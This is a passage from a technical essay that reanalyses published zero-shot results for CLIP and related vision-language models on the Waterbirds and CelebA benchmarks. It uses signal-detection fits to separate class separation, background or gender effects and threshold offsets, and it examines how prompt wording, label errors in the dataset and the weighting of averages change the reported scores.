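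The method uses the fact that a vision transformer, the type of network in this encoder, builds its embedding by addition. Each attention head, a unit that gathers information from across the picture, contributes one vector, and so does each of the feed-forward layers between them. The embedding *z* is the sum of these contributions *c<sub>i</sub>*. To find out which components carry information about places, Balasubramanian and colleagues described "location" with seven words: sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh. CLIP's text encoder turned the words into vectors, from which they derived a set of *K* perpendicular directions *w<sub>k</sub>*. The score of component *i* was then

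$$
\text{score}_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{corr}\left(c_i\cdot w_k,\; z\cdot w_k\right),
$$

with the correlations taken across ImageNet photographs. A component scores highly if its contribution rises and falls along these directions together with the whole embedding.

They chose the ten components most closely associated with location but not with "bird", and replaced each one's contribution with its mean over the Waterbirds images, so that it was the same for every image. They knew background was the attribute at issue, but they chose the components using words and ImageNet photographs, without fitting anything to the Waterbirds groups.

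The table gives their accuracies in per cent and the fitted values of *d*, *b* and *t*. For comparison, it adds DeiT, an image model that Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested, and OpenAI's CLIP, whose four accuracies come from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*.

| Classifier | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | *d* | *b* | *t* |
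|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, intact | 92.0 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 94.8 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 0.07 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ten components disabled | 81.4 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 85.7 | 1.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| DeiT, intact | 98.5 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 99.1 | 2.98 | 1.56 | 0.09 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3 | 70.1 | 90.5 | 99.1 | 2.70 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

For the intact ViT-B/16 model, the background shifts the score almost as much as the bird does. The two effects nearly cancel when they disagree, so accuracy is close to 50% in both mismatched groups. The full set of accuracies has the pattern that a background effect would produce. Disabling the ten components, an intervention aimed at information about places, reduced the fitted background effect by 78% and left the class separation almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the low accuracy of 50.7% came largely from the background.

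According to the fit, the intact model's worst-group accuracy would rise from 50.7% to about 76% if its background effect fell to zero and nothing else changed. Reliance on background therefore accounts for about half of the gap between 50.7% and 100%. The remaining errors would come mostly from weak class separation, since the offset is small.

DeiT's fitted background effect, *b*, is slightly larger than the intact CLIP model's, yet its worst-group accuracy is 22.6 points higher. DeiT separates the two kinds of bird nearly twice as well. If we ranked the two models by worst-group accuracy, we would wrongly conclude that DeiT has the smaller *b*. DeiT has no text encoder, so it isn't directly comparable to a zero-shot classifier, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair of models.

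OpenAI's CLIP also has a background effect, along with a considerable offset towards "landbird". In the fitted model, its worst-group accuracy would rise to about 81% without the background effect and about 82% without the offset, so the two matter about equally. The offset also helps explain why the background lowers accuracy less for landbirds than for waterbirds, since landbird accuracies near 100% can't differ much between backgrounds.

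These estimates are rough. The fitted accuracies are within 1.5 points of the published ones in the first three rows, but up to 3.5 points away for OpenAI's CLIP. Also, *d* and *b* are measured in units of the unexplained variation in each model's own scores. Disabling components can reduce that variation, which would make *d* and *b* larger even if the average scores stayed the same. The ratio *b*/*d* avoids this problem, and it fell from 0.93 to 0.20 in the ViT-B/16 model.

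### The training split in "average accuracy"

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can't replace the four group accuracies, because it depends on how the average weights the groups. With the training shares that Sagawa and colleagues used, birds on their usual background get 95% of the weight.

With the group sizes of the original dataset, the choice of weights changes the result of the ablation:

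| Weights for the average | Average, intact | Average, ten components disabled | Gap, intact | Gap, ten components disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the training split | 92.1 | 84.2 | 41.4 | 9.8 |
| Shares of the test split | 73.5 | 79.6 | 22.8 | 5.2 |
| Equal for all groups | 72.7 | 79.0 | 22.0 | 4.6 |

The predictions are the same in each column, but the intervention lowers average accuracy by 8 points when groups are weighted by their training shares and raises it by 6 when they are weighted by their test shares. Balasubramanian and colleagues weighted the groups equally, so they reported an improvement in both average and worst-group accuracy. With the older convention, they would have reported a trade-off between the two.

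This is because a background effect helps on matched images and hurts on mismatched ones, and an average weighted by training shares counts nearly all of the help and very little of the harm. In the earlier illustration, the classifier with the strong background effect would average 97.4% under training shares and 74.9% under test shares. The classifier with the threshold offset would average about 88% under both. Weighting by training shares therefore raises CLIP's average when its predictions agree with a correlation from a dataset it never used, and this accounts for almost half of the 41-point gap.

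### When the difference between backgrounds is causal

Waterbirds has an advantage over collections of ordinary photographs. Its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, so they could choose the background independently of everything else about a bird. Each bird in the test split appears on only one background, so the accuracies don't show what a model would have answered for the same cut-out on the other. But if waterbirds are assigned to water or land at random, the two groups have the same mix of species, poses and lighting, apart from chance differences. The difference between their accuracies then estimates the average causal effect of the background, as in a randomised trial.

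Sagawa and colleagues say they split each class equally between backgrounds, but they don't explain how they assigned individual birds. In their code repository, *group DRO*, they warn that rerunning the generating script produces a slightly different dataset because of random seeds. This is consistent with random assignment, which the causal reading depends on.

For the intact CLIP model, replacing land with water raised the share of "waterbird" answers by 41.3 points for waterbirds (from 50.7% to 92.0%) and 41.4 points for landbirds (from 5.2% to 46.6%). With the original group sizes, sampling error would be about ±4 points for waterbirds and ±2 for landbirds, so chance in how birds were assigned to backgrounds can't explain these effects. After the ablation, the effects were 6.8 and 11.3 points.

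Comparing within each class matters because the two classes differ in much more than their backgrounds. Even within a class, comparisons on ordinary photographs can be misleading. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (Kim, Lim and Song, 2022) gives the example of a model that recognises ducks only by their webbed feet and fails on a duck swimming in a pond. In real photographs, such a model would do worse on ducks with water behind them, even though it ignores the background. Random pasting removes this problem because a cut-out duck without visible feet is equally likely to be pasted onto a lake or a forest.

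Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, used the original CUB photographs without pasting the birds onto new backgrounds. They had a vision-language model judge whether water was visible behind each bird, and collected pictures for which two multimodal language models had given the wrong habitat. In their test set of 500, only 18 of the 208 misclassified waterbirds had water behind them. These counts alone can't establish a background effect, although the pattern looks like a strong one. A gull photographed without water may be flying overhead or sitting on a nest, which may make it harder to recognise.

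The same study shows that a low worst-group score can come with a background effect in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on corrected answers for these 500 pictures, then tested it on other photographs of the same species. Its accuracy was 60.9% for waterbirds on water and 80.6% for waterbirds on land, the reverse of the usual pattern. A likely reason is that 107 of the 125 birds with water behind them in the corrections were landbirds, so the model may have learned to associate water with the answer "land". It also did much better on landbirds, with 98.5% on water and 94.3% on land, which suggests an offset as well. A reader can't infer the direction of the background effect or the presence of an offset from the 24.3-point gap between the model's overall and worst-group accuracy.

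Even in pasted images, the background's causal effect comes from the whole scene, including its colours, brightness and clutter. Poor visibility in forests, such as dense bamboo, can't explain intact CLIP's errors. In the fitted model, it would make the class separation smaller on land, but the separation is 1.64 on land and 1.49 on water. The effect is also specific to the oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest used, and a field or a town might have a different effect. Random assignment shows that changing the background changes the answers, but it doesn't show which pretraining images taught CLIP to respond that way.

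### Faults in the pictures and labels

Some Waterbirds backgrounds already contain birds. If a landbird is pasted onto a lake with ducks, a classifier that answers "waterbird" may have recognised the ducks correctly, but the label refers only to the pasted bird. Ducks are more likely on lakes than in bamboo, so such pictures make the background's effect look larger than it is. Balasubramanian and colleagues made a new version of Waterbirds and discarded backgrounds with birds. This fault therefore can't explain the large effect in their CLIP model, but it may contribute to results on the original.

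Cutting and pasting also makes unnatural pictures. A bird may float in front of trees at the wrong size, or be lit from a different side than the scene behind it. If birds are assigned to backgrounds at random, flaws in the cut-outs are equally common on both backgrounds and mostly make the classes harder to tell apart. Mismatches between bird and scene may still affect one background more than the other, because a gull lit by open sky may look odder in a forest than over the sea. Both kinds of flaw may make accuracy on pasted images differ from accuracy on real ones. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on birds with the background masked out. Accuracy rose for two editing methods but fell from 93.4% to 89.0% for their own, so removing the background can itself change accuracy.

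Label errors can also lower worst-group accuracy. Some of CUB's species labels are wrong, and *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version that drops 119 images because their true species isn't among CUB's classes. For Waterbirds, a wrong species label matters only if it moves a bird between the waterbird and landbird classes, so labeling one gull species as another does no harm.

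A more systematic error mislabels entire species. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) built a task from Waterbirds and lists its 36 "seabirds", three of which are land species: the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee. The species table of Wang and colleagues, from five years later, also labels these three "water". The cause may be a script that searched species names for "tern", which is on the list of waterbirds that Sagawa and colleagues used. Such a script would also match "Eastern" and "Western". This is an inference from the names, but it accounts for every land species among the 36.

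CUB's test split has 5,794 photographs of 200 species, or about 29 per species, so the fault probably affects around 87 test images, or 7% of the test waterbirds. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% in each waterbird group but 100% in each landbird group. The fault therefore looks like a threshold offset towards "landbird".

If the CLIP models treat the three mislabelled species like other landbirds, leaving out the mislabelled images would reduce the fitted offset for OpenAI's CLIP from 0.49 to about 0.36. If the ViT-B/16 model's regenerated test images have the same fault, leaving out the mislabelled ones would raise its accuracy for waterbirds on land from 50.7% to about 54%, and landbirds on water would become the worst group at 53.4%. The background effect would remain large in both models, but differences of a few points between zero-shot scores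 could depend on these labels.

This fault affects trained classifiers less. If each species has CUB's average number of photographs, about 70 of the 1,113 training images labeled as waterbirds would show towhees, meadowlarks and pewees, so a network can learn to call these species waterbirds. CLIP was not trained on these examples, and when it correctly labels a towhee as a landbird, the evaluation counts an error.

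## How much does the Waterbirds score depend on the wording of the prompts?

In zero-shot classification, the class names in the prompts take the place of the 4,795 labelled training images, so a new pair of prompts makes a new classifier, with its own class separation, background effect and threshold offset. A published score for "CLIP on Waterbirds" therefore applies to one model with one pair of prompts. A network trained on Waterbirds doesn't use the class names, so renaming the classes "1" and "0" would not change its predictions.

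### What "waterbird" means

Sagawa and colleagues sorted the birds by species and used "waterbird" as an umbrella term for seabirds and waterfowl. The term is awkward for CLIP, which learned from web captions. People posting a photograph of a mallard probably write "mallard" or "duck" far more often than "waterbird", and hardly anybody calls a woodpecker a "landbird". "Waterbird" also contains the word "water", so when a lake in the picture pushes CLIP towards that prompt, the cause may be that CLIP associates these birds with lakes or that the lake matches the word "water" itself.

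On one reading, the phrase "a waterbird" itself leads the model to use the background. A waterbird is a bird that lives on or near water, so a text encoder that has learned English should place the phrase close to other sentences about water. Any bird on a lake then fits the prompt fairly well. A person who couldn't tell a grebe from a crow would also look at the lake, and it would be odd to say that person was relying on a spurious correlation, because the word refers to water.

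On the other reading, the score is low because CLIP associates water with certain birds. Its pretraining images showed ducks and gulls mostly on water, so a lake makes it score any bird as more like a duck or a gull. Researchers usually mean this when they call a low score a sign of a shortcut.

The two readings imply different results for prompts that don't mention water. If the word "waterbird" causes the whole background effect, the effect should nearly disappear when an evaluator replaces it with "mallard", "puffin" and similar names. If CLIP associates the birds themselves with water, the effect should remain. Pictures without birds would provide another test. On either reading, a picture of an empty lake should be closer to "a waterbird" than to "a landbird", but only on the second should it also be closer to "a puffin" than to "a woodpecker". Both causes may operate at once.

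A worked example by Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, shows why the score alone can't separate them. They treat each embedding as a mixture of concepts, where *z*<sub>water</sub> and *z*<sub>waterbird</sub> are perpendicular vectors of length 1, land is the exact opposite of water, and landbird is the exact opposite of waterbird. A picture *x* of a landbird over water and the two class prompts might then be

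$$
\begin{aligned}
x &= 0.7\,z_{\text{water}}+0.3\,z_{\text{landbird}},\\
c_W &= 0.4\,z_{\text{water}}+0.6\,z_{\text{waterbird}},\\
c_L &= 0.4\,z_{\text{land}}+0.6\,z_{\text{landbird}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The picture scores 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 for the waterbird prompt and −0.10 for the landbird prompt, so the classifier misclassifies it as a waterbird.

The example becomes more useful with letters in place of the numbers. Let *α* be the share of background in the picture's embedding and *β* the share of background in each prompt. The score for the waterbird prompt is then

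$$
\alpha\beta-(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)=\alpha+\beta-1,
$$

and the classifier gets a bird on the "wrong" background right only if *α* + *β* is less than 1. In the example the sum is 1.1. If an evaluator found wording that lowered *β* from 0.4 to 0.2, the sum would be 0.9 and the answer would be correct, although nothing about the image had changed. Replacing land with water shifts the scores by an amount proportional to *αβ*, so the background effect disappears if either share is zero.

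Adila and colleagues attribute the water component of the waterbird prompt's embedding to pretraining on too many pictures of water described as waterbirds. The ordinary meaning of the word could also explain it, and the arithmetic would be identical. If a prompt's embedding had no water component, the formula would give a background effect of zero even if the image encoder mixed a lot of background into every picture's embedding. A good score with well-chosen words therefore doesn't show that the image embeddings are free of background.

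### Published scores for the same models

Papers report quite different zero-shot scores for nominally the same CLIP model. The table adds baselines from Adila and colleagues and from *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) to those of Zhang and Ré. Both newer papers propose ways to debias CLIP, but the scores here, in per cent, are for the unmodified models.

| CLIP version | Source | Class prompts | Worst group | Average | Weights in the average |
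|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | "This is a picture of a [class_name]." | 36.6 | 92.2 | Probably training shares |
| ResNet-50 | Dehdashtian and colleagues | Experiment modelled on Zhang and Ré's | 39.6 | 77.3 | Probably training shares |
| ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | "This is a picture of a [class_name]." | 25.7 | 87.3 | Probably training shares |
| ViT-L/14 | Adila and colleagues | "a waterbird", "a landbird" | 27.3 | 88.7 | Compatible with test shares |
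| ViT-L/14 | Dehdashtian and colleagues | Experiment modelled on Zhang and Ré's | 45.3 | 84.4 | Probably training shares |
| ViT-B/32 | Zhang and Ré | "This is a picture of a [class_name]." | 47.0 | 88.8 | Probably training shares |
| ViT-B/32 | Adila and colleagues | "a waterbird", "a landbird" | 27.9 | 80.7 | Compatible with test shares |

The last column is mostly inference. Dehdashtian and colleagues report an average of 94.6% for their linear probe, with 13.2% in the worst group. That average is too high to have been weighted by each group's share of the test set, and so is the average for Zhang and Ré's linear probe. It is less certain whether either paper weighted its zero-shot results in the same way as its linear probe results.

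Sampling error can't explain the disagreements, because everyone uses the same test images and a frozen model gives the same answers every time. For ViT-L/14, Zhang and Ré's worst-group accuracy differs from Adila and colleagues' by 1.6 points, which is about ten test images if the worst group is one of the waterbird groups. Dehdashtian and colleagues report a figure nearly 20 points higher than Zhang and Ré's, though they say they followed the earlier paper's settings.

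Prompt wording may explain why papers report different scores, but comparing papers can't establish that it does. In the two rows for ViT-B/32, where the sentences are known, worst-group accuracy falls from 47.0% with the longer prompt to 27.9% with the shorter one. Yet for ViT-L/14, accuracy rises by 1.6 points with the same change. Either "This is a picture of" affects the two models very differently, or something else differs as well. Adila and colleagues loaded their CLIP models from open-clip, a software library that offers several sets of weights for the same architecture, so two models called "ViT-B/32" may have been trained on different web data.

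The two ResNet-50 results, by contrast, have similar worst-group accuracies (36.6% and 39.6%) but very different averages (92.2% and 77.3%), so the similar worst-group scores don't establish a successful replication. If both papers weighted the groups by their shares of the training set, birds on their usual background make up 95% of each average, and the second classifier must do far worse on those birds than the first. The two classifiers may also have different worst groups.

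### How much of the low score is a tilt towards "landbird"?

Adila and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.7% for ViT-L/14. If that is a plain average over the 5,794 test images, the model makes about 655 errors. The worst group, with an accuracy of 27.3%, must then be one of the waterbird groups, presumably the one on land, because the same accuracy on either landbird group, with 2,255 images each, would mean more than 1,600 errors. That waterbird group accounts for about 467 errors, and the other three groups account for the remaining 188.

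Even if all 188 misclassified landbirds were on water, the model would still classify nearly 92% of landbirds on water correctly, compared with 27% of waterbirds on land. Both groups have the "wrong" background, so a background effect alone would hurt them equally. The model must therefore also lean strongly towards "landbird". In the earlier signal-detection model of the four groups, the threshold offset *t* is at least 1.0. Setting it to zero while leaving the background effect unchanged would raise worst-group accuracy from 27% to at least 65%.

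This matters for the debate about wording because a change of wording can produce such an offset. If the model places "a landbird" slightly closer than "a waterbird" to bird pictures of all kinds, it will label every doubtful bird a landbird. That would explain this part of the score without either reading of "waterbird". However, the calculation assumes that the published average is a plain one. If it were weighted by training shares, waterbirds on land would carry only 1.2% of the weight, and we could infer very little from it about the other mismatched group, landbirds on water.

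### Changing only the text

Comparisons within a paper are more informative than comparisons between papers, because the weights, images and software stay the same. Zhang and Ré tried prompts that name the background as well as the bird, as did Adila and colleagues. This makes four prompts instead of two, such as "a waterbird on a land background", and presumably each image is classified as the kind of bird named in the closest prompt. Besides CLIP, Adila and colleagues tested two similar models: ALIGN, from Google, and AltCLIP, a version of CLIP with a different text encoder.

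| Model and source | Worst group, bird only | Worst group, background named | Average, bird only | Average, background named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Zhang and Ré | 36.6 | 55.9 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| ViT-L/14, Zhang and Ré | 25.7 | 27.4 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| ViT-L/14, Adila and colleagues | 27.3 | 10.4 | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B/32, Adila and colleagues | 27.9 | 43.5 | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| ALIGN, Adila and colleagues | 50.3 | 5.8 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
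| AltCLIP, Adila and colleagues | 35.8 | 29.4 | 90.1 | 82.4 |

Changing only the prompts shifted worst-group accuracy by 1.7 to 44.5 points, raising it for three of the models and lowering it for the other three. For ViT-L/14, the two papers report changes in opposite directions. ALIGN has the highest worst-group accuracy of Adila and colleagues' four models with the bird-only prompts, but the lowest when the prompts also name the background. A ranking of these models by "robustness" would therefore partly reflect how well the chosen prompts suit each model.

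One might have expected the longer prompts to help everywhere, since each kind of bird now has a prompt that matches each background. Suppose that the text encoder simply added a vector *p* for the bird and a vector *q* for the background. The best score for bird type *y* would then be

$$
\max_a\; \hat u\cdot(p_y+q_a)=\hat u\cdot p_y+\max_a\; \hat u\cdot q_a .
$$

The last term is the same for both kinds of bird, so it would cancel, and the result would depend only on the bird vectors (ignoring the normalisation of the prompts). Any water component already in *p* for "waterbird" would remain, so naming the background would neither help nor hurt. The large changes in the table mean that these text encoders don't combine the parts of a sentence this simply, and it is hard to predict from the English how a given phrase will change the boundary.

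ALIGN's average accuracy barely changed, while its worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 5.8%. If these are plain test averages, the group that ended at 5.8% must be one of the waterbird groups. Its accuracy had been at least 50.3%, so it lost at least 286 correct answers, and the other groups together must have gained slightly more than it lost. The new sentences mostly exchanged one set of errors for another. ALIGN itself did not change, so it would be strange to say that it had acquired a much stronger shortcut.

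Dehdashtian and colleagues also report results for a method by Chuang and colleagues that uses only text to remove an unwanted direction from the prompts' embeddings. For the ResNet-50, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 74.0% and average accuracy from 77.3% to 78.7%. The image embeddings did not change, so the 34-point gain in worst-group accuracy came from moving two text vectors, whatever the method's effect on shortcuts.

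### Species names in place of "waterbird"

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, the source of the four group accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP, uses species names as prompts instead of the umbrella terms. The waterbird prompts are the names of 43 species, from "Black footed Albatross" to "Least Tern", and the landbird prompts are the names of the other 157 species in CUB. The paper averages the embeddings of the names in each class to get one vector per class.

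Unlike the word "waterbird", this list specifies which birds the dataset counts as waterbirds. Many people would call kingfishers waterbirds because they catch fish, but the dataset labels its five kingfisher species, roughly 3% of the test landbirds, as landbirds. Species names in the prompts should therefore improve class separation as well as change the background effect.

The word "water" appears in none of the 43 waterbird names but in two landbird names, Northern Waterthrush and Louisiana Waterthrush. The landbird list also includes Seaside Sparrow and Marsh Wren. If the background effect came only from the word "water" in the prompt, it should have disappeared or even reversed slightly with these names.

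It did neither. The table gives three models' accuracies in per cent with these prompts, and the fitted class separation *d*, background effect *b* and threshold offset *t*. The second model is a CLIP that the paper's team trained on 12 million image-text pairs. The third, CLIPpy, was trained on the same pairs, but it starts from pretrained encoders and builds its image embedding by taking the maximum of each feature over all locations in the picture.

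| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | *d* | *b* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3 | 70.1 | 90.5 | 99.1 | 2.70 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| CLIP trained on 12 million pairs | 80.2 | 48.1 | 38.8 | 71.7 | 0.55 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| CLIPpy | 76.9 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 84.1 | 1.62 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The smaller CLIP loses 32 points on waterbirds and 33 on landbirds when the background doesn't match the bird. OpenAI's model loses 18 and 9. These drops are good evidence that CLIP links the birds themselves with water, either through their appearance or through captions that mention both albatrosses and the sea. They don't show how much the word "waterbird" would add. Averaging the species names may even preserve the link, since it cancels what is specific to each species and keeps what all 43 share, which could include water.

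The two CLIP models have almost equal background effects, and the smaller one has lower worst-group accuracy mainly because it is much worse at telling the birds apart. CLIPpy has a far smaller background effect than the CLIP model trained on the same captions, so the prompts and captions alone don't determine the size of the effect, which also depends on how the model turns a picture into an embedding.

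The difference between the 70.1% and Zhang and Ré's scores may not be due to the species names alone. The paper lists ViT-B/16 as its CLIP architecture, but it doesn't name the version next to the four accuracies. Zhang and Ré got 34.0% for ViT-B/16 with "This is a picture of a [class_name]." The 70.1% is about twice that, which would be a strikingly large effect for a change of wording.

But the scoring procedure also differs. An ordinary zero-shot classifier compares one embedding of the whole image with two prompts. Here the evaluators computed an embedding for each location in the image and compared it with three categories: waterbird, landbird and the single word "background". They discarded the locations closest to "background", measured how well the rest matched their own bird category, and chose the category with the better match. They describe this procedure for CLIPpy and the CLIP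 they trained, and apparently used it for OpenAI's model too.

Discarding background locations could reduce the influence of a lake even if the species names had no effect. It may have done little for CLIP, which according to the same paper tends to assign the main object's label to every location, including the surroundings. But the comparison with Zhang and Ré doesn't isolate the effect of the names, because the scoring and possibly the model also differ. The paper does report that its results "vary substantially" with the prompts chosen for the three categories. Isolating the effect of the word "waterbird" would require scoring the same embeddings with both sets of prompts in the ordinary way and comparing the fitted background effects as well as the minimum accuracy.

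The label fault described earlier also affects the species list. The list correctly classes the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as landbirds, but the dataset probably labels all three as waterbirds. If so, a model that recognised every species would score only about 93% in each waterbird group. The 88.3% for waterbirds on water is only about 5 points lower.

### Choosing prompts with group labels

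Zhang and Ré chose their template by its worst-group accuracy on the validation split, so they needed to know the bird type and background of every validation image. Little information passed from these labels to the classifier, since they were used only to choose among a handful of sentences, but they are the same kind of labels that define the score.

Choosing a template this way favours sentences that happen to balance the errors between the groups. A template with a smaller threshold offset will be chosen even if the background effect is just as large. The resulting score is that of the best template tried, and a user who wrote one sensible prompt without any labelled images should expect a lower score. Luck can also easily decide between templates of similar quality, because each waterbird group in the validation split has only 133 images, which gives an accuracy of 40% a standard error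 of about 4 points.

Zhang and Ré list one Waterbirds template for all their CLIP models. A template that works well for some models may work badly for others. That would help explain why ViT-L/14 scored 25.7% with the selected template, slightly below the 27.3% that Adila and colleagues got with the plain prompts "a waterbird" and "a landbird".

The template selected for CLOOB, a model related to CLIP, was "a [class_name]", which differs from the one used for CLIP. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, CLOOB had higher worst-group accuracy than CLIP (41.6% against 36.6%) but much lower average accuracy (60.4% against 92.2%). Worst-group accuracy alone would make CLOOB look more robust, even though it makes many more mistakes overall. Because both the model and the prompt changed, the comparison doesn't show how much either contributed to the difference.

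Zero-shot scores are much easier to interpret when a paper reports the exact prompts, whether labels were used to choose them, and the range of scores across all the templates tested. The range would let readers see whether a ten-point difference between two models is larger than the difference from rewording the prompt.

### Telling a model to ignore the background

Some newer vision-language models answer written questions about a picture, so an evaluator can define a waterbird for them as a seabird or waterfowl and tell them to ignore the background. CLIP can't follow such instructions. If both class prompts ended with "ignore the background", the text encoder would embed those words along with the rest, and whatever they added equally to the two embeddings would largely cancel when CLIP compared how well each prompt matched the image.

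For a model that follows instructions, the added instruction to ignore the background changes what the score measures. It measures whether the model can ignore the background when asked, instead of whether the model uses the background when nobody has mentioned it. A model might ignore the background perfectly when told to and still rely on water whenever a user just asks what kind of bird is in the picture. If it fails even with the instruction, it may be unable to separate bird from background, or it may have trouble recognising the bird on any background.

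The instruction also relies on knowing how the benchmark was built, since its writer already knows that the background is the misleading attribute, much as Zhang and Ré knew the groups when they chose a template. Running the same model on the same images with and without the instruction, and reporting accuracy for all four groups both times, would show whether the instruction reduced the background effect or just shifted the model towards one of the two answers.

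## Does the CelebA hair-colour score support the same conclusions?

The Waterbirds images were made by choosing a background for each bird, so we can attribute a gap in accuracy between backgrounds to the background itself. Nobody assigned gender to the people in CelebA, so its photographs of blond men and blond women may also differ in hair shade and length, lighting, the age of the people or the accuracy of the labels. Any of these could produce a gap in accuracy even if the model ignored gender.

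Dehdashtian and colleagues call CelebA's correlation between gender and hair colour spurious because hair colour doesn't depend on a person's sex. That may be true of natural hair, but people also dye their hair. The test split keeps the correlation, so a model could improve its average accuracy by using gender only to settle doubtful cases.

### How hair shade alone could produce the gap

Suppose a classifier measures only hair lightness and predicts "blond" above a fixed cut-off. Lightness has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the group averages differ as follows. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible if men labelled blond more often have dark blond hair and women without the label more often have highlights.

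| Group | Average lightness relative to the cut-off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | +1.50 | 93.3% |
| Blond men | +0.64 | 73.9% |
| Other women | −1.10 | 86.4% |
| Other men | −1.90 | 97.1% |

Blond men are the worst group, nearly 20 points behind blond women. If we fit the signal-detection model used for Waterbirds, with gender in place of background, the gender effect is 0.83, about as large as the background effect for OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. Yet this classifier has no information about gender.

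An evaluator could check this explanation by comparing men and women whose hair is equally light. CelebAMask-HQ marks the hair pixels in 30,000 CelebA photographs, so the evaluator could measure the shade. Matching on shade would still leave differences in hair length, lighting and age.

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, found signs of a hidden factor of this kind in networks trained on CelebA. They mapped which parts of a photograph influenced the prediction for each attribute, and measured how far each map overlapped with the map for "male". The overlap was 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair, although both attributes correlate about equally with gender. They then retrained the networks on subsets of CelebA with the correlation weakened from −0.5 to −0.1. The overlap fell for wavy hair but did not change for blond hair, so they suspected that something unlabelled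 links blond hair with gender. They cite earlier studies that had pointed to hair length and visible hair area as hidden biases in CelebA.

The maps show only which part of the image a network uses, not whether it responds to colour or shape there. The networks also used the hair region to recognise gender, which could contribute to the overlap. The experiment used trained networks, so it doesn't show what CLIP does, but it gives a reason not to treat the *Male* label as the only relevant difference between the groups.

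### Which group is worst?

According to *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022), ordinary training on CelebA teaches a classifier to treat "male" as a sign of "not blond". *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 45% accuracy on blond men for such a classifier. If a zero-shot score reflected the same correlation, blond men should also be the worst group in the zero-shot results, but many papers publish the lowest accuracy without naming the group.

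Some published worst-group scores can't be the accuracy for blond men. The test split contains 180 blond men, so their accuracy must be a whole number divided by 180. For example, 133 correct answers give 73.9% and 134 give 74.4%, so no result for blond men rounds to 74.0%. This check doesn't work for trained classifiers, because papers often average their scores over several training runs. The table applies the check to four published zero-shot scores for CLIP, in per cent.

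| CLIP version | Source | Worst group | Average | Possible with 180 blond men? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 74.0 | 81.9 | No |
| ResNet-50 | Dehdashtian and colleagues | 75.9 | 82.3 | No |
| ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | 62.1 | 71.9 | No |
| ViT-L/14 | Dehdashtian and colleagues | 72.8 | 87.6 | Yes, 131 correct |

If the evaluators used the whole test split, blond men are not the worst group in three of the four cases. The worst group in those cases is most likely women without blond hair. The low averages mean that these three classifiers wrongly label many people as blond, and if CLIP links blond hair with women at all, they will make this mistake more often for women.

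The score of 72.8% is different because its worst group is probably blond men. If women without blond hair had that accuracy, they alone would account for 2,657 errors, but an average accuracy of 87.6% allows only about 2,475 errors in total. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) reports the same two figures for ViT-L/14 with the prompts "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair" and "A photo of a celebrity with dark hair".

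*SpurLens* (2025) gives all four accuracies, in per cent, for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that answers written questions. The yes-or-no question was whether the person in the image has blond hair.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| Not blond | 74.8 | 81.7 |

The zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 74.8% is close to the scores of both ResNet-50 classifiers, but the worst group here is women without blond hair. Accuracy on blond men, the group on which trained classifiers fail, is 96.6%. Fitting the signal-detection model gives a class separation of 2.76, a gender effect of 0.26 and a threshold offset of 0.59 towards "blond". Removing the gender effect would raise the worst-group accuracy only to about 78%, while removing the offset would raise it to about 89%. Most of the avoidable error therefore comes from a tendency to answer "blond" too often for both men and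 women.

In this model, if women's photographs get somewhat higher "blond" scores than men's, blond men and non-blond women are both at a disadvantage. An offset towards "not blond" then makes blond men the worst group, while an offset towards "blond" makes non-blond women the worst group. The prompts can therefore change which group is worst while the gender effect stays the same.

When the worst group is women without blond hair, worst-group accuracy doesn't measure the correlation that CelebA is known for. In the training split, 76% of the women are not blond, so training on it is unlikely to make a classifier label brown-haired women blond. A zero-shot model may have learned to associate blond hair with women from its pretraining data, but testing for this requires comparing accuracy for men and women with the same hair label. For Qwen2-VL, the difference is 6.9 points among people without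 blond hair and 1.7 points among blond people, though differences in hair shade could explain either gap.

### How to describe people who are not blond

The literal prompt for CelebA's second class would be "A photo of a celebrity whose hair is not blond." Captions rarely mention what is missing from a photograph, so contrastive pretraining provides little signal for learning how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence. The prompt's embedding may therefore stay close to that of the "blond hair" prompt, because the two share nearly all their words.

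Let *h* be the difference between the embeddings of the "blond" prompt and its alternative, and *ū* the average embedding of all the test photographs. The score of a photograph with embedding *û* is then

$$
\hat u\cdot h=\bar u\cdot h+(\hat u-\bar u)\cdot h .
$$

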